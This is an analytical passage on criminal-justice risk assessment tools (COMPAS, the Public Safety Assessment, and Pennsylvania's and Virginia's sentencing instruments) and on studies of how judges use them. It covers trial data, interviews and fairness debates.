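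An even simpler rule helps explain the dispute about race. It predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. In Broward County, this rule wrongly flags black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, because the black defendants in the data are younger, with a median age of 27 against 33. The gap for COMPAS is larger. People may disagree about whether using age is fair, but a published rule at least lets them see how age is used.

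Simple models seem to lose little accuracy. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which short models predicted reoffending as well as complex ones. In her opinion, Abrahamson mentions another study, in which a model that used four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS.

Publishing a model lets the defence test whether a disputed fact changes the prediction, which none of the five warnings makes possible. It does not let a judge verify the prediction, and it does not prevent mistakes in the model's inputs. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history wrongly into a simple scoring system, and the defendant killed a bystander after his release.

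### The developer's reply

Jackson and Mendoza argue that every agency using Northpointe's instruments already has full access to the risk variables, the logic and the scoring process. They also accuse Rudin and colleagues of confusing secrecy with complexity, and point out that the search procedure in CORELS is hard to follow. The objection about the search procedure is weak, because a judge needs to understand the rule in front of her, and she can do that without knowing how a computer found it.

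Access for agencies is more important, but it helps in court only if the court receives the information. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012, yet four years later the state's lawyers could not establish how it used a defendant's sex. Rudin and colleagues also note that the agency's access does not extend to the person being scored.

The two sides may be moving toward agreement. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe was trying by 2020 to make its model public under a patent. A patent would let the company show the model to defendants and still stop competitors from copying it.

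### Duties to disclose in court and in medicine

The Wisconsin ruling requires nothing of the developer. Presentence reports must include the warnings, and judges must give independent reasons. By contrast, under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical software, mentioned in the section on chest X-rays, developers should let clinicians review a model's logic. On paper, this gives physicians more information about a model than the Wisconsin ruling gives judges.

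When the court decided Loomis's case, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a defendant's risk assessment results, and Washington State required it whenever a risk assessment report was available. Other states, including Wisconsin, let the judge decide. A Wisconsin judge is therefore free to disregard the score entirely if a warning persuades her to.

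## Published risk scores in pretrial hearings

COMPAS was hard to contest partly because nobody in court knew its formula. Judges in dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose formula is published. It is meant for pretrial hearings, where a judge decides whether to release someone awaiting trial, and on what conditions. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers chose its nine factors using the records of 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Eight of the factors concern the current charge and the defendant's record, and the ninth is age. The PSA does not use race or gender.

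### Scoring one defendant by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predicts whether a defendant will miss court, whether police will arrest him again before trial, and whether they will arrest him for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) prints all the points used in scoring, so anyone can work out a score.

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has a charge pending and one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a less serious offence), and he missed one court date last year. A dash in the table means a fact does not count towards that prediction.

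| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed court date | 0 | – | – |
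| No earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

The last row comes from a second set of published tables, which convert points into scores from 1 to 6 or, for violence, into a yes-or-no flag. For example, seven or eight points for a new arrest convert to a score of 5, and four points for violence set the flag to yes.

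The man's lawyer can now see which facts are worth disputing. If the missed court date was a clerk's mistake, his score for missing court falls from 4 to 3 and his score for a new arrest falls from 5 to 4. If he missed the date three years ago, only the score for a new arrest falls. If the pending charge was dismissed before this arrest, the score for a new arrest falls from 5 to 3 and the score for missing court stays at 4. Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS form, could not calculate how correcting the error would change his score.

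Publishing the table also lets people criticize it, as Rudin and colleagues hoped. The man loses two points on his 23rd birthday, although nothing else about him has changed. The current charge matters only if it is violent, and then only for the flag, so a drug trafficking charge would give him the same scores as a shoplifting charge. The tables also contain no percentages, so a judge can use them to work out exactly why the man scored 5, but not how many people with that score are arrested again.

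### What the judge receives

A score of 5 becomes a recommendation only when a jurisdiction applies its own policy for turning scores into conditions of release. That policy reflects local resources and how much risk officials will tolerate. The older version, the Decision Making Framework, could recommend detention, but the current Release Conditions Matrix does not. A jurisdiction can publish both how it calculates scores and how it turns them into recommendations, but the second step is a political choice that data on past defendants cannot settle.

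In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a printout with the three scores, the framework's recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, none of which count in the PSA.

PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing there for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving an attack on his fiancée, and a missed court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash. The defence asked for a signature bond, a written promise to return to court, with no money down. Asmus, who was presiding, called it a close call and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond. A single hearing can't show how often the score settles a close case, or whether the decision would have been different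 without it.

### The Dane County trial

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score's effect on real judicial decisions, held in Dane County. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA in every eligible case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not manipulate them. The published analyses cover 1,891 people, each counted once, from the first year of the trial.

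Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) mainly asked whether the judge required cash bail or accepted a signature bond. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, they treat the framework's advice as a simple choice between the two. The counts in the next table come from that paper.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
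| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions, and the second row supports this. But the lower rows show that the judge paid some attention to it. When the judge had the printout, cash bail became more common for people the PSA rated as risky and slightly less common for the rest, and the two changes cancelled out. Agreement with the PSA rose by 5.6 percentage points, more than chance would easily produce.

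Selective labels make it harder to establish whether these decisions were better, since nobody can observe whether a person given cash bail would have returned to court on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this with the method from the opening section. Here are the real numbers for missed court dates, from the first release of the data.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
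|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, came to court | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The judge correctly gave signature bonds to 51.6 per cent of people when deciding without the PSA and 51.1 per cent when deciding with it. Because randomisation made the two groups alike, this means the judge needlessly demanded cash about half a percentage point more often with the PSA. The visible mistakes, signature bonds given to people who then missed court, were 0.2 points more common. The overall error rate was 0.8 points higher with the PSA, which is indistinguishable from no change.

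On these raw counts, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the defendants' characteristics and records, and describe their estimates as relatively precise. They find no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The data are provisional. The share of defendants who missed court was 29 per cent in the first release and 18 per cent in the slightly updated version that Ben-Michael and colleagues used. Their data covered about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and they present their results as an illustration of their method. Anyone relying on the exact figures should check them against the trial's final report to the county, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

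The trial also can't isolate the effect of publishing the formula, since no judge received the same scores with the formula kept secret. A judge who sees the printout in half of all cases may learn which factors the PSA counts and apply them in the other half, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Imai and colleagues assume that one case does not influence the next, and report some evidence for that assumption.

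The county ended randomization before the results were in. In the December 2019 memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The researchers still had up to two years of outcomes to collect.

### Following the score every time

A judge who always followed the PSA's recommendations would have required cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, compared with the actual 25 per cent. Because nobody tried this, Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only upper and lower limits for the error rate. The limits are tight enough to show that following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's own decisions did. It would not have clearly reduced the number of people released who then missed court or committed a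 crime.

Which system is preferable depends on how bad a needless demand for cash is compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the judge alone is preferable if the needless demand is at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, the threshold is about 0.35 times as bad. The data did not favour the PSA alone at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

Part of this result comes from the framework rather than the nine factors. The comparison uses the framework's recommendation, and local officials decided which scores should lead to cash bail. A more lenient framework would have produced fewer needless demands for bail from the same scores. The researchers also had Llama 3, an older open language model, decide from the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judge.

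The PSA's recommendations were too inaccurate for the judge to do much better by following them more often, and the judge did not reliably reject the right ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the cases in which seeing the PSA would most help the judge predict new crimes. Their best rule was to show it only when both numerical scores are fairly high and the violence flag is present, which would lower the error rate by only one percentage point.

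The PSA's average effect was small, but Imai and colleagues found hints that it made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men who would be risky to release. It had no substantial effect on racial differences. They call the evidence on gender suggestive, and only 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women.

### Fading use and uneven departures in Kentucky

A trial early in a tool's life may also miss how people use it once the novelty wears off. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), Megan Stevenson's 2018 evaluation of risk assessment in Kentucky found that judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then fell just as sharply when official support for it waned. Radiologists using the AI for blood clots instead rejected less of its advice over time, but neither change proves that people had learned how accurate the advice was.

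Alex Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) and found that when the recommended default was release without money bail, judges overrode it more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. When a published formula leaves out race, anyone can confirm that it does, but the judge deciding whether to depart from the score can still see the defendant's race.

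The Kentucky studies compare periods and defendants without randomisation, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the Dane County trial. But the size of the effect is consistent with a broader review of pretrial and sentencing studies, *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), which concludes that AI decision aids have so far had at most modest effects.

### How judges use scores in a five-minute hearing

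Esthappan's own study helps explain why. Between July 2022 and July 2023 he interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in different parts of the United States, 44 per cent of the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. He also interviewed lawyers and pretrial officers and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts. Each court had a different risk tool, and three of the four included factors that the PSA leaves out, such as employment or drug use. His findings are therefore about risk scores in general, and some of the complaints he heard do not apply to the PSA.

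Hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most commonly about five minutes. Esthappan describes judges under pressure to get through the caseload, satisfy the law, and withstand public criticism. He argues that they cited scores when that eased one of these pressures and disregarded them otherwise.

Caseload affected how closely judges looked at a score, and publishing a formula doesn't help a judge who has no time to look at it. A judge Esthappan calls Brown said that when a score was high, he wanted to know what had produced it and whether he agreed. But when he rushed into court unprepared, he opened the file and went straight to the number. Brown therefore skipped the reasons behind a score when he was relying on it most, and had time for them when he could read the whole file and needed them least.

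Under the law, judges are supposed to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions that are sufficient. One judge, Garcia, dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old man charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score rested on a long criminal history. In a hearing Esthappan observed, she also dismissed a low score and detained a man charged with battery involving a gun with a high-capacity magazine. She may have been wrong about either man, but each time she had a reason that the score did not already include. The PSA also ignores weapons, and a judge can at least see from its published table that she is not counting the gun twice.

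Public criticism falls mostly on mistaken releases, and some of the judges had to stand for re-election. Judge Hall admitted that when a victim wanted someone locked up and he did not, he sometimes justified his decision by saying that the law and the score had guided it. Most hearings Esthappan observed opened with a standard statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave other reasons.

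Esthappan concludes that judges used scores to legitimise punitive decisions, but his examples are more mixed. Hall used a score to defend a release, and Garcia departed from scores in both directions. The argument that the system as a whole leans towards punishment is more convincing, because a judge can end up in the newspaper if releasing someone despite a high score goes wrong, but almost never for jailing someone despite a low score. Esthappan also cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges departed from scores in a punitive direction more often after a released local defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a violent crime, even though that arrest did not change the new defendant's risk or score.

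Interviews can't show how often any of this happens. Judges may also give an interviewer a neater account of their reasons than they could have given during a hearing.

### Why most judges say they follow the score

A national survey seems to contradict this account of selective use. For *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* (2019), DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues surveyed judges, lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions. According to Esthappan, 63 per cent of the judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79 per cent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations.

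The Dane County figures show how both can be true. When the judge did not see the PSA, the decisions still matched its recommendations in 70 per cent of cases, because both were based on much of the same criminal record. Seeing the printout raised that rate by 5.6 percentage points. Even a judge who had never read a score could therefore truthfully tell a survey that her decisions were often consistent with it. The survey measured agreement, while Esthappan studied how judges use a score, which matters most in the minority of cases where the score conflicts with their own view or where they expect to have to defend the decision.

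In interviews at three early PSA sites, reported in *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues found that even judges who liked the PSA tended to see it as confirming what they had already decided. These judges recommended it for less experienced colleagues. All of them found some value in it, and they commonly described it as one tool among many. They considered overriding it in domestic violence cases, where they wanted the victim's statement, and one was inclined to override high scores for people who repeatedly miss court on minor nuisance charges.

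In the survey, 79 per cent of judges said they usually decide in line with the recommendation, but only 63 per cent said they usually agree with the score. At least 16 per cent therefore usually follow advice they do not usually agree with. Some may respect local policy, and others, like Hall, may find the score useful to point to.

One judge in the interviews thought that judges are right about half the time, the tool about 60 per cent of the time, and the two together about 80 per cent. The researchers did not test this, and the Dane County trial found no sign of such a gain. Another judge wanted to know what percentage of people with a given score return to court. The published tables omit this percentage, which would help a judge decide how much weight to give a score of 5.

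A judge may also find a score less informative than its designers hoped because most scores are unremarkable. Judge Williams, in Esthappan's study, found very high or very low scores useful, but not those in the middle, "where everybody would expect to be". In Dane County, middling scores were the most common for both missed court dates and new arrests. Williams's view also fits the rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues derived from the trial data, which would have shown the judge the PSA only in the most extreme cases.

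### What lawyers do with a public formula

People other than judges can also read the table. For *Risk Roulette*, Robson (2024) observed pretrial hearings in New Jersey, interviewed lawyers there, and analysed more than 560 cases. New Jersey law requires judges to use the PSA but also to weigh other views of the defendant's risk, including those of the prosecution and the defence. Robson calls this institutional algorithmic aversion, meaning that the legislature wrote its distrust of the algorithm into the rules for using it.

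The judge in New Jersey also gets both PSA scores and a recommendation, which may conflict. The state's framework lists crimes for which the recommendation is always "no release", whatever the scores are. If the 22-year-old shoplifter's charge were on that list, his recommendation would change even though his scores stayed the same. Robson found that these conflicts shaped what judges did more than either the score or the recommendation alone, so a study that does not separate the two can misread a judge who departs from the recommendation to follow the score.

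Some lawyers challenged the tool's factors, its calculation, or its accuracy for the defendant. Others accepted the calculation but argued that the court was misusing the result. The same lawyers defended the tool in one case and attacked it in the next, depending on which helped their side. Esthappan saw judges do something similar, but it is less troubling in lawyers because their job is to argue for one side and the other side can respond.

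In the rare cases where lawyers did not make these arguments, the usual patterns in judges' decisions appeared less often. Robson takes this as a sign that judges rely on lawyers to interpret a conflict between score and recommendation. Cases without argument may differ in other ways, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it suggests that much of a published formula's practical value depends on someone at the hearing using it. Judges in three of Esthappan's four courts said that a shortage of public defenders often left defendants without a lawyer. A defendant who represents himself in a five-minute hearing is unlikely to know that a missed court date from three years ago should add one point to his score instead of two.

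## Sentencing risk tools in Pennsylvania and Virginia

Judges who use the PSA see the defendant's scores and can look up how staff calculated them. Pennsylvania also published the formula for its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, but judges there never see the score. Since July 2020, their sentencing form has shown only whether they should seek more information about the defendant. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) describes interviews with 15 of the state's criminal court judges, nearly all of whom ignored the instrument.

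### Ten years of proposals and hearings

A 2010 law required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, the agency that writes the state's sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk tool. Judges could use it to estimate whether someone would reoffend, decide whether that person needed a fuller assessment, or find people suited to alternatives to prison. The Commission developed the tool from the records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. It published five proposals between 2015 and 2019 and scheduled 19 public hearings on them.

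Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 testimonies, which were overwhelmingly negative. Civil liberties groups and community organisations argued that criminal records reflect racial bias in policing and the courts, and that a score based on those records would carry the bias into sentencing. County probation officers, who would have to write extra reports, called the tool "an unnecessary burden in time, effort, and resources". By August 2019 the Commission's vice-chair, Representative Stephens, wanted to "put this to bed", according to WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019).

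The Commission changed the tool in response. An earlier version counted any new arrest as reoffending, while the final one counts only arrests that lead to a conviction, because arrests depend heavily on whom the police choose to stop. The tool leaves out race, and also county, which many critics saw as a stand-in for race. According to the adopted regulation, in the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, the tool is about equally accurate for all races, and any difference favours black offenders, whose risk it tends to underestimate. That does not fully answer the critics, because the Commission measured accuracy against later convictions, which can reflect the same bias as arrests.

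### The scale and the outside review

The tool adds up points for seven facts: age, sex, the number of earlier convictions, the types of earlier offence, the type of current offence, whether there are several current convictions, and any juvenile record.

| Score | Category | Share of offenders | What the judge's form shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low risk | About 18% | "Additional Information" |
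| 5–11 | Typical risk | About 78% | "NA" |
| 12–18 | High risk | About 4% | "Additional Information" |

Anyone under 21 gets 5 points for age, and anyone over 49 gets none. A 20-year-old with no record therefore cannot count as low risk.

In December 2018 the Commission asked Carnegie Mellon University for an outside review, which a team of master's students finished in May 2019. The Commission followed two of their four recommendations. It dropped a separate scale for crimes against people, which had produced too many false alarms, and it raised the threshold for high risk from 10 points to 12. It rejected the recommendations to stop using the high-risk category and to remove sex from the formula.

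The argument over the high-risk category turned on these figures, from the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019).

| | No new conviction | New conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted low risk | 19,431 | 3,507 |
| Predicted high risk | 10,967 | 11,947 |

Reading the table by row, the students found that 48 per cent of the people predicted to be high risk had no new conviction, which they thought was too many. The Commission preferred to read it by column. The tool had rated 77 per cent of the people with a new conviction as high risk and 64 per cent of those without one as low risk. The Commission thought this disproved the "myth" that the tool did no better than a coin flip. The ACLU of Pennsylvania, a civil liberties group, repeated the coin comparison after the Commission adopted the tool.

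The Commission was right that the tool predicts better than a coin flip. About a third of these people had a new conviction, so "high risk" labels assigned by coin flip would be right only a third of the time, whereas the tool's were right 52 per cent of the time. But a judge needs to know how often a "high risk" label is right, and 52 per cent gives little basis for a decision.

However, neither side's figures describe the final high-risk category, which contains only the 4 per cent of people with the highest scores. The table splits people into two almost equal halves, with nobody classed as typical risk. Predictions for the final category should be right more often, which was the purpose of raising the threshold.

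The Commission kept sex in the formula on the grounds that removing it would hurt women. The formula adds one point for being male. If the Commission had removed that point, it would also have lowered the thresholds by one, so men's categories would have stayed the same, but women would have faced lower thresholds with unchanged scores. With the thresholds then in use, the share of women rated low risk would have fallen from 30.5 to 17.3 per cent, and the share rated high risk would have risen from 7.9 to 14.0 per cent. People can still object to using sex at all, but they know exactly how the tool uses it, which Loomis did not.

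### How the judge's form lost its score

Under the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), judges would have received a Sentence Risk Assessment Summary that listed the factors behind the defendant's score, the risk category, the reoffending rates for each score and the accuracy of the scale. A chart would have shown where the defendant stood among other offenders. The judge would have had to consider the summary before sentencing and state the risk category in open court.

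The Pennsylvania Bar Association voted unanimously against the tool but suggested that, if the aim was to get judges more background reports, probation offices could prepare them without showing judges the score. Judges might still guess whether the score was high or low, but a guess would harm the defendant less than an actual number.

The Commission took up the idea in its 2019 proposal, which described the Commission's approach as "complete transparency" and cited the summary as an example, but also removed it. The form would say only "RNR Report Recommended", meaning a report on the defendant's risk, needs and likely response to treatment. The adopted version changed this to the vaguer "Additional Information Recommended".

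The Commission wanted to avoid labelling people as high risk, and the regulation "expressly disavows" using the tool to increase punishment. A judge who cannot see the score can hardly cite a high one to justify a longer sentence, or a low one to justify a shorter sentence. Many critics considered the change a partial victory. Hannah Sassaman, a community organiser in Philadelphia, said the final tool would be "considerably less damaging" than earlier versions, although the ACLU still objected to the data behind it.

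The Commission publishes the points and the reoffending rates, so a lawyer could calculate the score. A Pennsylvania judge would also have to work it out from the published formula, whereas Loomis's judge had the scores but not the formula.

The short message is also ambiguous, because it is the same for low-risk and high-risk defendants. One judge told Pruss that people know it comes from the risk tool and may worry about how dangerous the defendant is. That worry would usually be mistaken, because if 18 per cent of offenders are low risk and 4 per cent are high risk, about four in five of these messages concern low-risk people. A judge can often tell which group a defendant is in from their age and record, but then the message adds little to what the judge already knows.

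### Why judges ignored the tool

Only two of the 15 judges regularly looked at the message, and neither could remember it affecting the decision to order a report. Five called the tool "useless" or "worthless". In its own analysis, the Commission also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss attributes this to three features of the organisation around the tool.

The risk tool can affect a sentence only if its message leads the judge to order a presentence report and the report then changes the judge's mind. Pennsylvania judges can choose whether to order these reports, and counties have settled habits about doing so. Some judges ordered them for every trial case, some only for serious ones, and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties in the study, the reports contained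 facts that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant.

Ordering a report can also do harm. A report may take 60 days or more, and low-risk defendants often face only short sentences. One judge refused to let a defendant "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so". That judge may have been right, since a defendant who would otherwise have gone home gains nothing from waiting in jail for a report. The Commission had expected to recommend reports in about 9,750 cases a year, but probation offices got no extra money to write them. One probation officer had feared "a flood of cases" and was relieved that it never came.

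The second cause Pruss gives is the Commission's alterations. Some judges wanted information that earlier versions would have given them. One said "Show me the math", and another would have preferred the words high, moderate or low. But restoring the summary might not have changed many sentences, because judges also asked for things it never contained, such as which sentences make people less likely to reoffend. In Dane County, the judge saw full PSA scores and decided much as before.

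The third cause is that judges knew very little about the tool. The Commission had promised six months of training from January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where on the form the message appeared. One did not believe the tool was in use in the county and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. All but two of the judges had some misconception about the tool, such as thinking it showed them risk scores. More training might not have helped much, since another judge had an online training session running in the background during the interview.

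### Whether distrust explains the result

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, which psychologists usually attribute to a lack of confidence in algorithms. Pruss argues that this does not explain what happened in Pennsylvania. The judges did criticise the tool's predictions, but mostly later in the interviews, when she asked about other concerns. A slight majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. Of the four who actively promoted it, only one regularly consulted this tool. Another, a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment, preferred the more detailed instrument that the county's probation officers already used, calling it "shinier and faster".

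The judges who could not find the message are better evidence for her view, because they had not noticed the tool and so could not have rejected it out of distrust.

Her sample makes the argument weaker than it looks, though. Of the 86 judges she approached, 15 agreed to take part, and she thinks they were probably more familiar with risk tools than most. That strengthens her finding that judges ignored the tool, because less interested judges are unlikely to have used it more. Her claim about distrust gets no such support, since judges who dislike algorithms may well have declined to spend an hour discussing one. If so, distrust would be more common among the state's judges than among the 15. But some judges declined because they knew nothing about the tool, which fits her third cause.

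Even among the 15, about half worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity, and one said within seconds that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". A reason can be important even if it comes up late in an interview. Distrust also partly explains the second cause, since the Commission removed information from the form in response to people who distrusted the tool. Pruss accepts that distrust explains much of the public's resistance.

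Her interviews show that judges can ignore a tool without distrusting algorithms, but not how much distrust would have mattered if the form had displayed a clear score that every judge knew about.

### Later views and present status

Pruss concludes that risk tools of this kind should be abolished because they cost a great deal and have not been shown to improve sentencing. Pennsylvania's experience supports abolishing its own tool. It is weaker evidence against tools that give judges more information, though Pruss also cites studies from other states that found small, uneven or fading effects.

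In *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, Goldrosen and Strange (2025) examine the same history by asking what makes people accept an institution's decisions as fair. They find that the public remained sceptical despite a long, open development process, because of concerns about procedural fairness, racial bias, sex discrimination and due process. They recommend that policymakers engage thoughtfully with the public, use transparent methods and check their procedures rigorously. The advice is sensible, but Pennsylvania had already held years of hearings and published its methods. Critics could use the hearings to remove the parts of the tool they feared, but nobody made sure that what remained was useful to judges.

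The tool is still officially in force. A bill introduced in September 2019, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Pennsylvania 2019 HB1799 Introduced* (2019), would have repealed the requirement to have such a tool, but the requirement was still law in 2026. In September 2026 the tool was still on the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page. The Commission also lists a revalidation report among its publications. Revalidation normally checks whether scores still predict reoffending, and a tool can pass that check even if no judge looks at it.

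### Virginia's recommendations for low-risk offenders

Virginia gives judges a much clearer recommendation. After the state abolished parole in 1994, its legislature wanted to prevent prison overcrowding by diverting a quarter of the lowest-risk drug and property offenders who would otherwise go to prison. Its Nonviolent Risk Assessment, used statewide since 2002, is a public worksheet. For theft, it scores five factors: age, sex, earlier felony convictions, earlier imprisonment, and whether the person was already under legal supervision, such as probation. If the total is below a cut-off, the worksheet recommends an alternative sentence. Otherwise, the prison term in the state's guidelines stands. Judges may depart from either recommendation.

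*Assessing Risk* (2019), by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, examines how judges use Virginia's sentencing risk tool. In the 2016 fiscal year, 7,416 offenders had a completed worksheet, and 46 per cent of them scored as low risk.

| | Received an alternative sentence | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, alternative recommended | 42% | 58% |
| Higher risk, no alternative recommended | 23% | 77% |

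Most low-risk offenders therefore did not get the recommended sentence. Judges also gave alternative sentences to 941 higher-risk offenders without a recommendation, about four in ten of all alternative sentences. The gap between 42 and 23 per cent does not prove that the worksheet influenced anyone because, as in Dane County, judges might have reached many of the same decisions without it.

Forty-eight per cent of these alternative sentences still included time in a local jail, though less than the person would have served in state prison.

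Individual judges gave alternative sentences to anywhere from 7 to 85 per cent of low-risk offenders. Some of that spread will be chance, because a judge who sentences only a few low-risk offenders can easily end up with an extreme percentage. But the rates for whole circuits, the state's judicial districts, also ranged from 22 to 67 per cent, even after Garrett and Monahan left out circuits with fewer than 40 eligible defendants.

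Ignorance of the tool does not seem to be the main reason. Garrett and Monahan surveyed all of the state's circuit judges, and 85, just over half, replied. A strong majority of those who replied knew the tool, usually considered its results, and agreed that the risk of new crimes should count in these sentences. About 12 per cent were uncomfortable with risk assessment or preferred their own judgement, including one who paid "very little attention" to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." On these figures, distrust is too rare to explain most of the 58 per cent, unless the judges who did not reply were far more hostile.

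The judges' explanation was that they had nowhere to send people. Three-quarters said local treatment, such as drug and mental health programmes, was less than adequate or almost non-existent. Garrett and Monahan checked this against spending and service records and found that judges in the best-resourced areas imposed alternatives without jail 71 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in the poorest. These percentages cannot be shares of all low-risk offenders, since only 42 per cent of that group received any alternative, so they are useful only for comparing areas. Areas that spend more on treatment may also have more lenient judges. The pattern is still consistent with the judges' explanation, and explaining the score more fully would not create more treatment places.

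Following the tool more closely would not necessarily have made sentencing fairer either. Pruss cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia's risk assessment, which found that judges sentenced black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But it also found that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool, because youth raises the score. Many judges instead treated youth as a reason for leniency.

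## How researchers study these tools in hospitals and courts

Court records like Virginia's show how often judges depart from a recommendation, but not whether they read it or why they decided as they did. To learn that, researchers have to watch people at work or talk to them. Such studies are part of sociotechnical research, which examines a tool together with the people, rules and organisation around it. Lebovitz and colleagues' study at Urbanside and Pruss's study in Pennsylvania, both described earlier, had to use very different methods.

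| | Urbanside hospital | Pennsylvania courts |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | More than 500 hours of observation over ten months | Interviews of 30 minutes to two hours |
| People | 40 radiologists in three departments | 15 judges out of 86 approached, 3 probation officers, 4 current or former Commission staff |
| Record | Notes on more than 1,000 cases, and 33 interviews | Audio recordings, transcripts and a memo on each interview |
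| Other sources | Vendor documents, regulatory filings, technical papers | Public testimony, recorded Commission meetings, visits to two courthouses |

(The abstract of Pruss's paper counts 23 interviewees, but her account of the method adds up to 22.)

### Access and sampling

Lebovitz and colleagues began in late 2018 by attending radiology conferences and vendors' events, and started fieldwork at Urbanside in January 2019. They used ethnography, in which researchers spend a long time among the people they study and record what they do. Access to one hospital let them watch dozens of radiologists, whereas Pruss had to recruit judges one at a time through emails, letters and follow-up phone calls. Some judges declined because they knew nothing about the risk tool, an early sign of what she would find.

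Before the interviews, Pruss hired two consultants from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, a community organisation, at $40 an hour. One had been in prison, and the other supports prisoners and their families. They helped her settle the research questions and commented on a draft of her interview guide. One consultant feared that the tool would make judges more likely to ignore a defendant's humanity, so Pruss added questions about judges' concerns and about the personal facts they consider in sentencing. About half of the judges then raised the same worry, although some might not have mentioned it unprompted.

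Sampling means choosing whom or what to study. Pruss looked for judges who differed in county, politics, age, race, experience and attitude to risk tools. She also used snowball sampling, in which each participant suggests others. This helps researchers reach people who don't answer letters from strangers, but participants tend to suggest people like themselves.

The researchers at Urbanside also sampled cases. They recorded a thousand cases in 500 hours, or about two an hour, whereas a breast radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients a day. Their notes probably leave out many of the cases read while a researcher was in the room. The notes do include cases read without AI, for example during technical outages or for satellite sites with different equipment. These cases showed how much checking radiologists did without AI, which made it easier to recognise when they were responding to it.

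### Recording what people do and say

The Urbanside researchers took detailed notes by hand, then typed them up and expanded them after leaving the hospital each day. Because Urbanside is a teaching hospital, radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud to trainees, so the researchers could write down thoughts that would otherwise have gone unspoken. Twenty-one of the 33 interviews were informal conversations during work or short breaks, often about a case the radiologist had just read. The other 12 were longer and covered the job and its technology more generally.

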